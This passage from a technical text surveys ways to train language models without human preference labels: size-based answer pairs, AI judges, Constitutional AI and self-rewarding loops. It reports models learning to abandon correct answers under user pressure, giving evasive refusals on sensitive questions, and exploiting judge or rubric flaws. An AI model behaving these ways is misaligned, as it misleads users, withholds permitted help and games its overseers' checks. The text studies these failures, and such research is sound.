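Geng and colleagues tested the idea on Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. To build its preference data, large models answer 271,000 prompts and GPT-4o scores the answers. The scoring alone costs about $10,000, while one human label per prompt would cost about $180,000 at the summarization price. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting policy, an 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but used a small model to write every preferred answer and an even smaller one to write every rejected answer. They then trained the policy with DPO and averaged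 its scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Average score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, scored by GPT-4o | Various models, mostly much larger | 63.0 |

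The best small pair matched the original data while using about 6% of the computation to generate answers. Model size was also a good substitute for the judge. When GPT-4o relabelled the same Qwen answers, it agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on its labels gave an average score of 62.9. The recipe also matched the preference data for another open model, OLMo 2, with average scores of 55.0 and 54.8.

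These experiments compare one kind of synthetic label with another. Geng and colleagues did not train a policy on human comparisons, and the benchmarks mostly measure knowledge, mathematics, programming and the ability to follow instructions rather than human preferences. The small models also depend more on human work than ALMoST's did, because the small models' developers had already trained them to follow instructions. Any human feedback used in that training influences the new policy but is not counted in its annotation budget.

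### Why two mediocre answers can teach

Imitation moves a model towards the quality of its examples, while preference training moves it in the direction that separates the preferred answer from the rejected one. Geng and colleagues showed this difference in a simple experiment that used the number of bold section headings in an answer as an artificial measure of quality. Their Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average.

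Training the model to imitate answers with three headings reduced the average number of headings to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two raised the average to 81.1, as the model learned to make nearly every word a heading. Reversing the labels reduced the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it.

The same reasoning works for quality in general if the stronger model's errors are not too closely related to the policy's. Geng and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. The classifier is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on its angle to the ideal direction $\theta^*$. If the classifier in training is 80% accurate and the two models that supply its labels are 70% and 60% accurate, the cosines of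 their angles to the ideal are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31.

Write the stronger and weaker models' directions, scaled to length one, as $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$. Each consists of a part that points towards the ideal and an error, $e_c$ or $e_r$, at right angles to it. On average, preference training moves the classifier along the difference:

$$\theta_c - \theta_r = (0.59 - 0.31)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

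The part along $\theta^*$ is positive, so it points the right way even though both models are worse than the classifier they are teaching. Training helps at first if this part outweighs any tendency of $e_c - e_r$ to reinforce the classifier's existing error $e_0$. With $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the three cosines, the condition is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\, e_c - e_r \rangle$$

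The left side is about 0.10 in this example. The right side is usually small if the errors are random, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of models would improve the classifier. Training for too long would still make the classifier learn the models' errors.

Language models are much more complicated, but an experiment with Llama supports the basic idea. Geng and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter version. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

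In mathematics, a model can improve from pairs whose final answers are both right or both wrong. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) describes a test on 3,500 problems with four kinds of pairs, covering every combination of correct and incorrect answers. All four raised the trained model's score from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Preferring one wrong solution to another helped, perhaps because the preferred one had better reasoning. But preferring a wrong solution to a correct one also helped, which suggests that some of the improvement had little to do with the quality the labels were meant to capture.

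### When the gap is too small or the models are too strong

Geng and colleagues trained policies on answers from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the models' answers from 1 to 5. Policies generally improved as the gap between the two models' average ratings grew, then levelled off at a gap of about 0.55. Preferred answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter model helped less than expected from the gap, probably because that model was much weaker than the policy.

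Two pairings made the policy worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model supplied the preferred answers, and a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model supplied the rejected ones. During training, the policy became less likely to produce both the preferred and the rejected answers. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop in likelihood does the most damage when both answers are much better than the policy's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

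*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a related problem with judged data. The developers tried to update an older preference dataset by generating answers with better models, but the new data brought no improvement, probably because all the answers were too good to differ much. They got better results after changing the procedure to keep a clear gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

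Size can also be a poor guide to quality on difficult tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checks size-based labels against known correct answers. In most pairs, both answers were wrong, so the check could rank only 17.6% to 23.6% of them. Among those, the size rule was right 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on tasks for AI agents but only about 66% to 67% on reasoning tasks. In another experiment, training a stronger model on pairs from a 7- and a 3-billion-parameter model, both trained to search for information, lowered its score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. The paper suggests that different training conditions had taught the two smaller models different skills, so the 7-billion-parameter model was not simply a better version of the other.

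### Learning to recognize the author

The logistic regression argument holds only if the two models' errors are largely unrelated to the policy's. But a single pair of models can differ consistently in ways that have nothing to do with quality, and DPO will learn those differences too, as it did with the bold headings.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong such a clue can be. Suppose the larger model uses some irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, in a share $p_c$ of its answers, and the smaller model in a share $p_r$. If the two models write independently, someone who sees only that feature and guesses when both answers are alike will identify the preferred answer with accuracy

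$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred answer 75% of the time. More comparisons from the same two models won't weaken this clue, but drawing both answers from a varied pool of models can, because the model that uses more bullet points won't always write the preferred answer.

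Delta learning did much worse in their experiments than in those of Geng and colleagues. Training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 policy on the original data, which had answers from many models and labels from an AI judge, raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other policies, with up to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with a single pair than with the judged data.

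Length was an obvious clue to the preferred answer in some of the datasets. The preferred answer was longer in about 82% of the Qwen pairs and 87% of the Gemma pairs, compared with 55% in the judged data. The OLMo pairs also produced poor results, even though their preferred and rejected answers differed almost not at all in length. A simple classifier that saw only the formatting of answers to grade-school math problems separated preferred from rejected answers fairly well for one pair of models and perfectly for another.

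Curci and colleagues could not remove all these clues, so they could not prove that the clues caused the damage. Instead, they drew answers from nine models and used benchmark scores to choose which model's answer to prefer. This improved the average gain for three of four policies, including a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, whose gain rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. The results remained well below those from the judged data, so variety explains only part of the difference.

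The conflict with the earlier findings is unresolved. Geng and colleagues matched the results of OLMo 2's judged data using a larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, and answers from Qwen 2.5. Curci and colleagues did not test that pair, and the two studies used different benchmarks. Delta learning can match judged data, but it may not do so with a new pair of models.

### Use in open models

Olmo 3's developers combined the size rule with an AI judge. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the DPO data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct version. In 125,000 comparisons, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the preferred answer and the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 chose between answers from a pool of 23 models. Another 10,000 covered multi-turn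 conversations. According to *Olmo 3*, the size-based and judged comparisons improved different skills, and the combination worked better overall.

The size-based half also made the model more likely to abandon correct answers. Blank and colleagues asked models factual questions and then told them that their correct answers were wrong. The Olmo policy switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after DPO on the full dataset. Training on the size-based comparisons alone raised the rate to 35%, while training on the judged comparisons alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

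The larger Qwen model gives in to such pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, and the policy apparently learned this difference along with the difference in quality. When the researchers reversed the labels, the policy's rate of giving in fell to 0.6%. Across 15 policies trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the two models' rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in how often the trained policy gave in.

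Reading the comparisons would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of them contained a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed a model abandoning a correct answer. Preferred answers were no more likely than rejected ones to agree with the user. Removing the 60,000 comparisons that seemed most responsible for the effect did not reduce it. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models that give in to users about equally often. In practice, this means drawing answers from a large pool and using a judge.

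Other developers have reused the Olmo comparisons. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on a related set, in which the same two Qwen models wrote out their reasoning. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few of its many sub-networks. DPO at first made it less accurate than the SFT model, although the same recipe did not do this to a conventional model. After the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks, DPO improved the answers without harming the model's reasoning.

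## Labels from a language model acting as judge

An AI judge reads both answers before labeling a pair, whereas a rule for building comparisons assigns the label before anyone reads them. The judge can therefore also label pairs that no rule can rank, such as two answers from one model to the same prompt. Full RLHF often relies on people to label such pairs, and a judge can replace those people without any other change to the pipeline if its choices resemble theirs.

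### How a judge labels a comparison

Lee and colleagues used the largest PaLM 2 model as the judge. Google had trained it to follow instructions but not to compare answers. Their prompt starts with instructions. The short version contains only a request to choose the better answer, while the detailed version resembles the guidelines that human annotators receive. For summaries, the detailed version defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. A few worked examples can come next, followed by the text and the two candidate answers. The prompt ends with an unfinished line such as "Preferred Summary=".

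The researchers read the probabilities the judge gives to "1" and "2" as the next token after that line, so the judge doesn't have to write anything. They rescale these probabilities to add up to one, then swap the order of the two answers, repeat the call and average the results.

Suppose the prompt for the question about South Africa's president lists the Zuma answer first. The judge gives "1" a probability of 0.36 and "2" a probability of 0.54, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens. Rescaling the first two to sum to 1 gives 0.40 and 0.60. With the Ramaphosa answer first, "1" gets 0.81 and "2" gets 0.09, or 0.90 and 0.10 after rescaling. The Ramaphosa answer gets the higher probability both times, but by a wider margin when it comes first. Averaging its two probabilities, 0.60 and 0.90, gives a label of 0.75 for the Ramaphosa answer and 0.25 for the Zuma answer.

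This is a *soft label*, whereas a person's mark is a hard label of 1 or 0. If $q$ is the soft label for answer A, the reward model's loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -q \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-q) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

The loss is lowest when the reward model's probability equals $q$. For a label of 0.75, this happens at a reward gap of 1.10. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training keeps pushing the two rewards apart. At a gap of 1.0, where the reward model's probability is 0.73, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of 0.02 for the soft label and 0.27 for a hard label.

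Soft labels therefore record how close the judge rated the comparison, which a single human label can't do. This extra information helps only if the judge's probabilities match how often people choose each answer. For example, people should choose answers rated at 0.75 about three-quarters of the time.

The judge can also generate an explanation before it chooses. The researchers first replace the unfinished line with a request to explain which answer is better. They then add the judge's explanation to the prompt, restore the unfinished line and read the two probabilities as before.

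### What raises agreement with people

Lee and colleagues tried 11 combinations of instructions, examples and reasoning. They measured how often the judge's choice matched the human label on summaries and on conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness sets.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short instructions | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
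| Short, reasoning | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, reasoning | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, reasoning, two examples | 76.8% | 67.4% | 69.2% |

The figures for summaries are higher partly because the researchers counted only confident human labels for summaries but did not filter the conversations this way. Each task had only 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

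Reasoning raised agreement by 1.2 to 1.4 points on all three tasks when the instructions were short. With detailed instructions, it added 0.6 points on summaries and almost nothing on conversations. Detailed instructions helped only with summaries, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the greater complexity of that task.

Worked examples helped only with harmlessness. On summaries, adding eight examples to the detailed instructions lowered agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. The researchers also tried ten random examples, one at a time, with the short instructions, to check whether a badly chosen example was to blame. The best reached 76.1%, the same as with no example. They suggest that the judge could already do the task without examples and that the examples were a distraction.

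The size of the judge affected agreement far more than the wording of its prompt did. On summaries, agreement was 78.0% for the large PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for the small one and 62.7% for the extra-small one, a range of 15 points. The best prompt improved on the simplest by less than two points.

A weak judge's labels can still train a useful reward model. The reward model trained on the extra-small judge's labels was 66.4% accurate, higher than the judge's agreement rate. The two figures come from different sets of comparisons, but such a gain is plausible because a reward model that learns from many labels averages out some of the judge's random errors.

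### Several explanations instead of one

Lee and colleagues found that averaging the labels from 16 explanations gave lower agreement than using one. To get different explanations, they had to raise the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable token. Agreement fell from 78.0% with one explanation to 76.2% with 16 at a temperature of 0.3, and to 72.8% at 1.0.

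In one of their examples, a Reddit user had adopted kittens that turned out to have a parasite and wanted the adoption fee back. At a temperature of 0, the judge chose the longer of two summaries, which named the parasite, Giardia. At a temperature of 1.0, it chose the shorter one and gave as a reason that it mentioned the diagnosis, although only the longer one did.

Averaging four explanations gave nearly the same agreement as averaging 16, so adding samples did not recover the lost agreement. However, the researchers did not report results for a single explanation at the higher temperatures, so averaging may have raised agreement slightly while the randomness lowered it more.

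*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) found a small benefit from averaging five explanations, on 438 comparisons that Anthropic researchers had written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The two studies used different models and comparisons, so their results don't contradict each other. Because the results differ, a project should test averaging on its own human labels before paying for the extra calls.

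### Position bias

Swapping the answers matters because judges often favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues counted how often each judge picked the same position in both orders, and so chose a different answer after the swap.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Same position both times | Position favoured in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% | 18% | First, 94% of the time |
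| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% | 21% | Second, 91% of the time |
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% | 56% | Second, 99% of the time |

A judge choosing at random would pick the same position half the time, so the extra-small model was less consistent than chance. The direction of the bias also differed between models, so a developer cannot correct for it without measuring it.

A little algebra explains what the averaging achieves. Suppose the judge's preference for answer A, on the logistic scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, is $s$, and its preference for whichever answer comes first is $b$. The two calls then give A the probabilities $\sigma(s+b)$ and $\sigma(s-b)$, and the label is

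$$q = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\sigma(s+b) + \sigma(s-b)\big]$$

This average is above one half exactly when $s$ is positive, so the label favours the answer that the judge prefers on its merits. But the bias moves the label closer to one half. With $s = 1$, the label is 0.73 for an unbiased judge, 0.61 when $b$ is 2 and 0.52 when $b$ is 4.

With soft labels, a strongly biased judge mostly teaches the reward model very little, rather than something false. Rounding the labels to 1 or 0 would remove this protection, because a label of 0.52 would count as much as one of 0.99. The protection also depends on the bias being equally strong in both orders, which may not be true for every pair.

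### Scoring answers during training

A reward model fitted to earlier answers becomes less reliable as training changes the policy. Lee and colleagues call such a reward model *stale*. Periodically collecting new labels from people or a judge model reduces the problem but takes time.

Lee and colleagues removed the reward model instead and had the judge score each answer as the policy produced it. In this method, *direct RLAIF*, the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10. As with comparisons, the researchers use the probabilities of the possible scores rather than a single written number:

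$$s(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid x, y)$$

If the judge gives a probability of 0.1 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 9, the weighted average is 7.4. The researchers then rescale it to lie between −1 and 1, so 7.4 becomes about 0.42. The average can distinguish two answers that would both get a 7 if the judge had to choose one number. The judge also sees only one answer at a time, so position bias can't arise.

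In a summarization test that used the extra-small PaLM 2 as the judge for both policies, people preferred the policy trained directly on the judge's scores to the one trained through a reward model 60% of the time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model may have lost some of the judge's knowledge when it learned from the labels, or that it may have become less accurate as the policy's summaries drifted from those it was trained on. Their experiment changed both factors at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

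Direct scoring requires more judgements than labelling comparisons. Labelling 92,000 comparisons in both orders takes 184,000 judgements. The researchers trained their policies for eight passes over roughly 117,000 Reddit posts, and scoring directly throughout would require about 935,000 scores. They chose the extra-small judge to save computation, even though it had the lowest agreement with people. A project with a large judge may use less computation if it labels comparisons once instead.

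The judge also stays fixed throughout training. Unlike a reward model, it doesn't depend on a particular set of answers, but the policy can still learn to exploit its mistakes.

### Written principles in place of labels

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used the instructions in a judge's prompt to set out how an assistant should behave. They wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution. Under one of them, the judge picks the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Language models applied these principles in two training stages, one based on imitation and the other on comparisons.

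The process began with a model that Anthropic had already trained by RLHF to be helpful, but not harmless. It answered prompts that people had written to provoke harmful behaviour, a practice known as *red teaming*. In one example, a user asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model suggested an app. The researchers then asked the same model to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it replied that breaking into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then asked it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advised against breaking in.

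The model repeated the critique and revision four times for each prompt, each time with a principle chosen at random. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all the revised answers. They added ordinary helpful answers from the RLHF model so that the new model would stay useful.

The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. Many critiques were wrong or exaggerated, but the revisions still tended to improve the answer. Large models revised about as well without a critique, but the researchers kept the critiques because they gave some insight into the model's reasoning.

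In the second stage, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each red-team prompt. A separate pretrained model chose between them according to a randomly selected principle. This judge's probabilities for the two options served as a soft label, as in Lee and colleagues' later procedure. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels, then used it for ordinary reinforcement learning.

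The judge's labels covered only harmlessness. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the labels. At $0.67 each, the price of a label in the summarization task, the human labels would cost about $91,000. People also wrote 42,496 of the red-team prompts, and a language model wrote the other 140,335. The starting model's helpfulness also came from human feedback.

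Bai and colleagues expected that developers could also do without human labels for helpfulness, but left that for future work. Their experiment therefore shows how to remove human labels from one part of the task when many are available for another.

#### How confident the labels should be

When the judge gave no written reasoning, its probabilities were fairly realistic, and soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When it reasoned first, its explanation usually stated which answer was better, so the probability that followed was close to 0 or 1.

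The researchers dealt with this by *clamping* the probabilities, replacing any outside a chosen range with the nearest value inside it. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly, and 40% to 60% improved them further. Without clamping, the trained policies gave more extreme answers.

The loss function pushes the reward gap towards 4.6 for a label of 0.99, 1.4 for a label of 0.8 and 0.4 for a label of 0.6. Clamping therefore keeps the judge's choice but limits how strongly one comparison can separate two rewards. Christiano and colleagues had protected their robots' reward predictor in a similar way by assuming that people sometimes answer at random.

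#### Changing a rule instead of relabelling

Principles are easier to revise than a large collection of labels, because the judge can relabel the same comparisons using the new principles. When Bai and colleagues trained their policies for too long, the models became harsh with users or added stock phrases of reassurance to most answers. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory and exaggerated responses, and the behaviour seemed to improve.

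Anthropic's human labels had a flaw that was harder to fix. Workers in the earlier project had chosen the more harmless answer, and refusing to discuss a subject is always harmless, so the model trained on their choices often gave evasive replies to sensitive questions. For *Constitutional AI*, the researchers wanted the model's answers to explain any objections. They changed the instructions for people evaluating the finished models but still trained their RLHF model on the old labels. This gave the constitutional models an advantage in the evaluation that was unrelated to whether a person or a model had supplied the labels.

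The number of principles had no noticeable effect on how harmless the revised answers were, but using all 16 to label comparisons made the reward model more robust than using only one. The researchers chose the principles informally and recommended that a wider group develop them in future. Unlike a mistaken label, which affects one comparison, a badly worded principle can affect every comparison the judge applies it to.

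### A model that judges its own answers

*Constitutional AI* used separate models as the judge and the policy by its second stage. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a single model for both and repeated the process, so that each round of training might improve the model's judgments as well as its answers.

The researchers started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and trained it on two small sets of examples. The first contained 3,200 human-written answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The second contained 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. To make these, the researchers had a fine-tuned Llama 2 write a short justification and a score from 0 to 5 for answers that people had already ranked. They kept an evaluation only if its scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had.

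Each round then has four steps:

1. A language model writes new prompts in the style of the Open Assistant ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and the researchers average the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a comparison, unless they tie, and the model trains on all the comparisons with DPO.

The scoring prompt awards one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. With this additive scale, the model's scores put pairs of answers in the same order as people did 65.1% of the time, even before it had seen any examples of judging. With another five-point scale, which described each level of quality separately, agreement was only 26.6%. Random ordering would agree about half the time, so the model probably gave many pairs the same score.

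The researchers ran the loop twice, first with 3,964 comparisons and then with 6,942. They evaluated the answers by having GPT-4 compare them with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length, relative to the seed-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on example answers only | – | 65.1% | – |
| Trained on both seed sets | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
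| After one self-judged round | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| After two self-judged rounds | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The model improved as a judge even though none of the new training data involved judging. Yuan and colleagues think this is because it became better at following instructions in general. But 13.6 of the 16.6 points it gained came from the 1,630 examples that depended on human rankings. The two self-judged rounds added the other 3 points, and the test set of 541 examples is too small to rule out chance as the cause of that gain.

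The answers also more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. The researchers acknowledged that this may explain part of the rising win rate. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers themselves preferred the later models.

Improvement was uneven across subjects. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the final model scored 9.10 on writing, humanities and similar subjects, up from 8.60 for a model trained only on the example answers. On mathematics, programming and reasoning, the gain was smaller, from 3.93 to 4.17. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions, the score fell from 57.5% to 53.1% over the two self-judged rounds. The researchers suggest that the method mainly helps a model use its existing knowledge better.

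The loop also relied on other models more than its name suggests. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on its large collection of human comparisons, wrote the new prompts. Claude 2 compared versions of the model during training so that the researchers could decide when to stop. Neither supplied the preference labels.

As with delta learning, the gap between good and bad answers was essential. When the researchers trained the model only to imitate its highest-scoring answers, it did not improve.

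### Where self-judging loops stall

Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds in which the model judged its own outputs, and they expected the gains to level off eventually. Later experiments have found signs of a plateau within about four rounds, which could have several causes.

#### The judge stops improving

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) attributes the problem to the quality of the judge's labels, which stops rising because the loop trains the model to write better answers but never directly trains it to judge them. The paper proposes having the model evaluate its own evaluations.

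For each prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model wrote seven answers and judged each one 11 times. The researchers picked the answer whose scores varied most, because the model was least certain about it. The model then compared pairs of its own judgements of that answer and decided which had applied the scoring criteria better. It compared each pair in both orders, and the researchers gave less weight to wins in whichever position it tended to favour. They used the best and worst judgements as a preference pair for DPO, along with the usual pairs of answers.

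To keep answers from growing longer, the researchers also treated all answers with scores near the top as equally good and chose the shortest as the preferred answer. From those with scores near the bottom, they chose the longest as the rejected answer. Average length then stayed nearly constant.

| Round | Loop without judge training | Loop with judge training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% |
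| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% |

The figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4. The fourth round added only 0.6 points in the ordinary loop, but 4.0 in the loop with judge training. The loop with judge training also slightly outperformed SPPO (38.8%), a similar method whose separate reward model was trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 labels.

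This result is weaker evidence for the stagnant-judge explanation than it first appears. After three rounds, the two loops were less than a point apart, so the evidence comes mainly from a single round on a benchmark of 805 prompts. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, so the largest advantage appeared after that training had ended, perhaps because its effects took time to show. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a stagnant judge as the cause of saturation and reward hacking, but the original work presented this as a hypothesis.

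#### The answers become too similar

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the comparisons between preferred and rejected answers. As a model improves, its worst answers improve along with its best ones. They ran an ordinary self-rewarding loop for four rounds on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and had GPT-4o mini score the answers. The score gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size.

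The DPO update explains why this matters. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the change to the model is proportional to

$$\beta\,\big(1 - \sigma(\hat r)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward gap that the policy already implies. Each term in the square brackets is the direction that would make one of the answers more likely. If the model represents the two answers in nearly the same way, the directions nearly cancel, and the comparison has almost no effect. The factor in front cannot make up for this, because it is never larger than $\beta$.

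Wang and colleagues restored the gap between preferred and rejected answers by taking them from different stages of training. They use the original model's worst answer as the rejected one if it scores lower than the current model's worst. For the preferred answer, they first train a temporary copy of the current model, then use the copy's best answer if it scores higher than the current model's best. The current model scores all the answers. Like comparisons built by rule, this method relies partly on an expected difference in quality, since a later version of a model is usually better than an earlier one.

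The temporary model doubles the training in each round, so the researchers compared two rounds of their method with four of the ordinary loop. Their method's win rate on the same benchmark of 805 prompts was 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for the ordinary loop. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts also judged by an AI, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored 34.4 with their method and 21.5 with the ordinary loop.

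A judge that doesn't improve and answers that become more alike could both slow the same training loop. Neither study measured the cause that the other proposed, so the relative importance of the two causes is unknown. Both studies also measured progress mainly with AI judges, and a policy that learns to get high ratings from one AI judge may also get them from another.

#### The model reinforces its first guess

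The theory of these loops points to a more basic limit. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees for a simplified version in which the model writes no evaluations. An answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it, and each round measures the KL penalty from the current model. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives

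$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\log \pi_t(y \mid x)/\beta} = \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

Each round shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. With $\beta = 1$, a model that gives one of two possible answers 60% of the time would give it 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. This helps if the model's most probable answer tends to be correct. If that answer is wrong, the loop makes the mistake more frequent.

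The guarantees don't apply directly to the loops of Yuan and colleagues, because writing out a judgement may reveal errors that the model's probabilities alone would not. But the same concern remains, because the judge and the policy share the same knowledge, and a model may also favour its own style. Without human labels or some other outside check, the loop cannot correct an error that the model makes as both policy and judge.

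*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) makes the judge's task easier in mathematics by having the model judge individual steps of a solution instead of giving the whole solution a single score. The judge has less to verify in each decision, and the label identifies where two solutions begin to differ in quality.

### Judges trained to reason, and rubrics

Lee and colleagues got their judge to reason only by prompting it. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to write a justification before its score, and *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* added training on which justifications were better. More recent work has tried to train such judges without any human labels.

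*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) describes a judge for models that work with both images and text. The judge has 11 billion parameters and trained for four rounds on synthetic pairs of answers and its own written reasoning about them. Over those rounds, the share of its output that passed the researchers' filters and could be used for training rose from 19% to 43%. The final judge performed comparably to Claude 3.5 and a 90-billion-parameter Llama model on VL-RewardBench, a test for judges of this kind.

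The researchers also checked whether the reasoning itself had improved. In a blind comparison of 20 examples, they preferred the later reasoning in 55% of cases and the earlier reasoning in 10%. The sample is small, but the check is useful because a judge can learn to pick the right answer for poor reasons. Progress varied between subjects, and some skills improved steadily while others rose and fell from round to round.

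*Rubrics* change what the judge has to decide. Yuan and colleagues used the same five criteria for every prompt, so the judge had to work out what "useful" or "relevant" meant in each case. A rubric written for a single prompt lists what a good answer to that prompt should contain. The judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer meets:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, c_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

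Here $c_k$ is 1 if the answer meets item $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the item's weight. For the question about South Africa, a rubric might give three points for naming Cyril Ramaphosa, one for advising the user to check a recent source, and one for leaving out irrelevant material. The Ramaphosa answer would get a reward of 1.0 and the Zuma answer 0.2. A small judge that can't reliably compare two long answers may still tell whether an answer contains a particular name.

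A rubric can score any number of new answers to its prompt, while a comparison label applies only to the two answers that a person read. Rubrics therefore don't become outdated as the policy changes, and an expert may accomplish more by writing them than by comparing answers. However, someone has to write a rubric for every prompt. A language model can do this, but it may leave out the same things it would overlook as a judge. A policy can also learn to write answers that satisfy every item in a rubric but are poor overall.

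The methods in this section differ widely in how much human work they still need.

| Method | Human preference data | Other human contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 3,000 to 4,000 labels per task, to choose the judge's prompt | Instructions and worked examples |
| Bai and colleagues | 135,296 helpfulness comparisons | 16 principles and 42,496 red-team prompts |
| Yuan and colleagues | The rankings behind 1,630 judging examples | 3,200 example answers |
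| *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* | The judging examples of Yuan and colleagues | Any that Meta used to train the starting model |
| *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* | None for training the judge | Any used to train the starting model |

The smallest numbers in the table are low partly because they leave out human data used to train the starting model. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* started from a version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to follow instructions, so a team that began with a raw pretrained model would need more human data to get the same result.

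The same applies to developers' own reports. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* gave exact numbers for both kinds of label, but it was published in 2022. The figures for Olmo 3 leave out any human comparisons that OpenAI collected to train GPT-4.1, which judged about half of the data.

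## Choosing which comparisons people label

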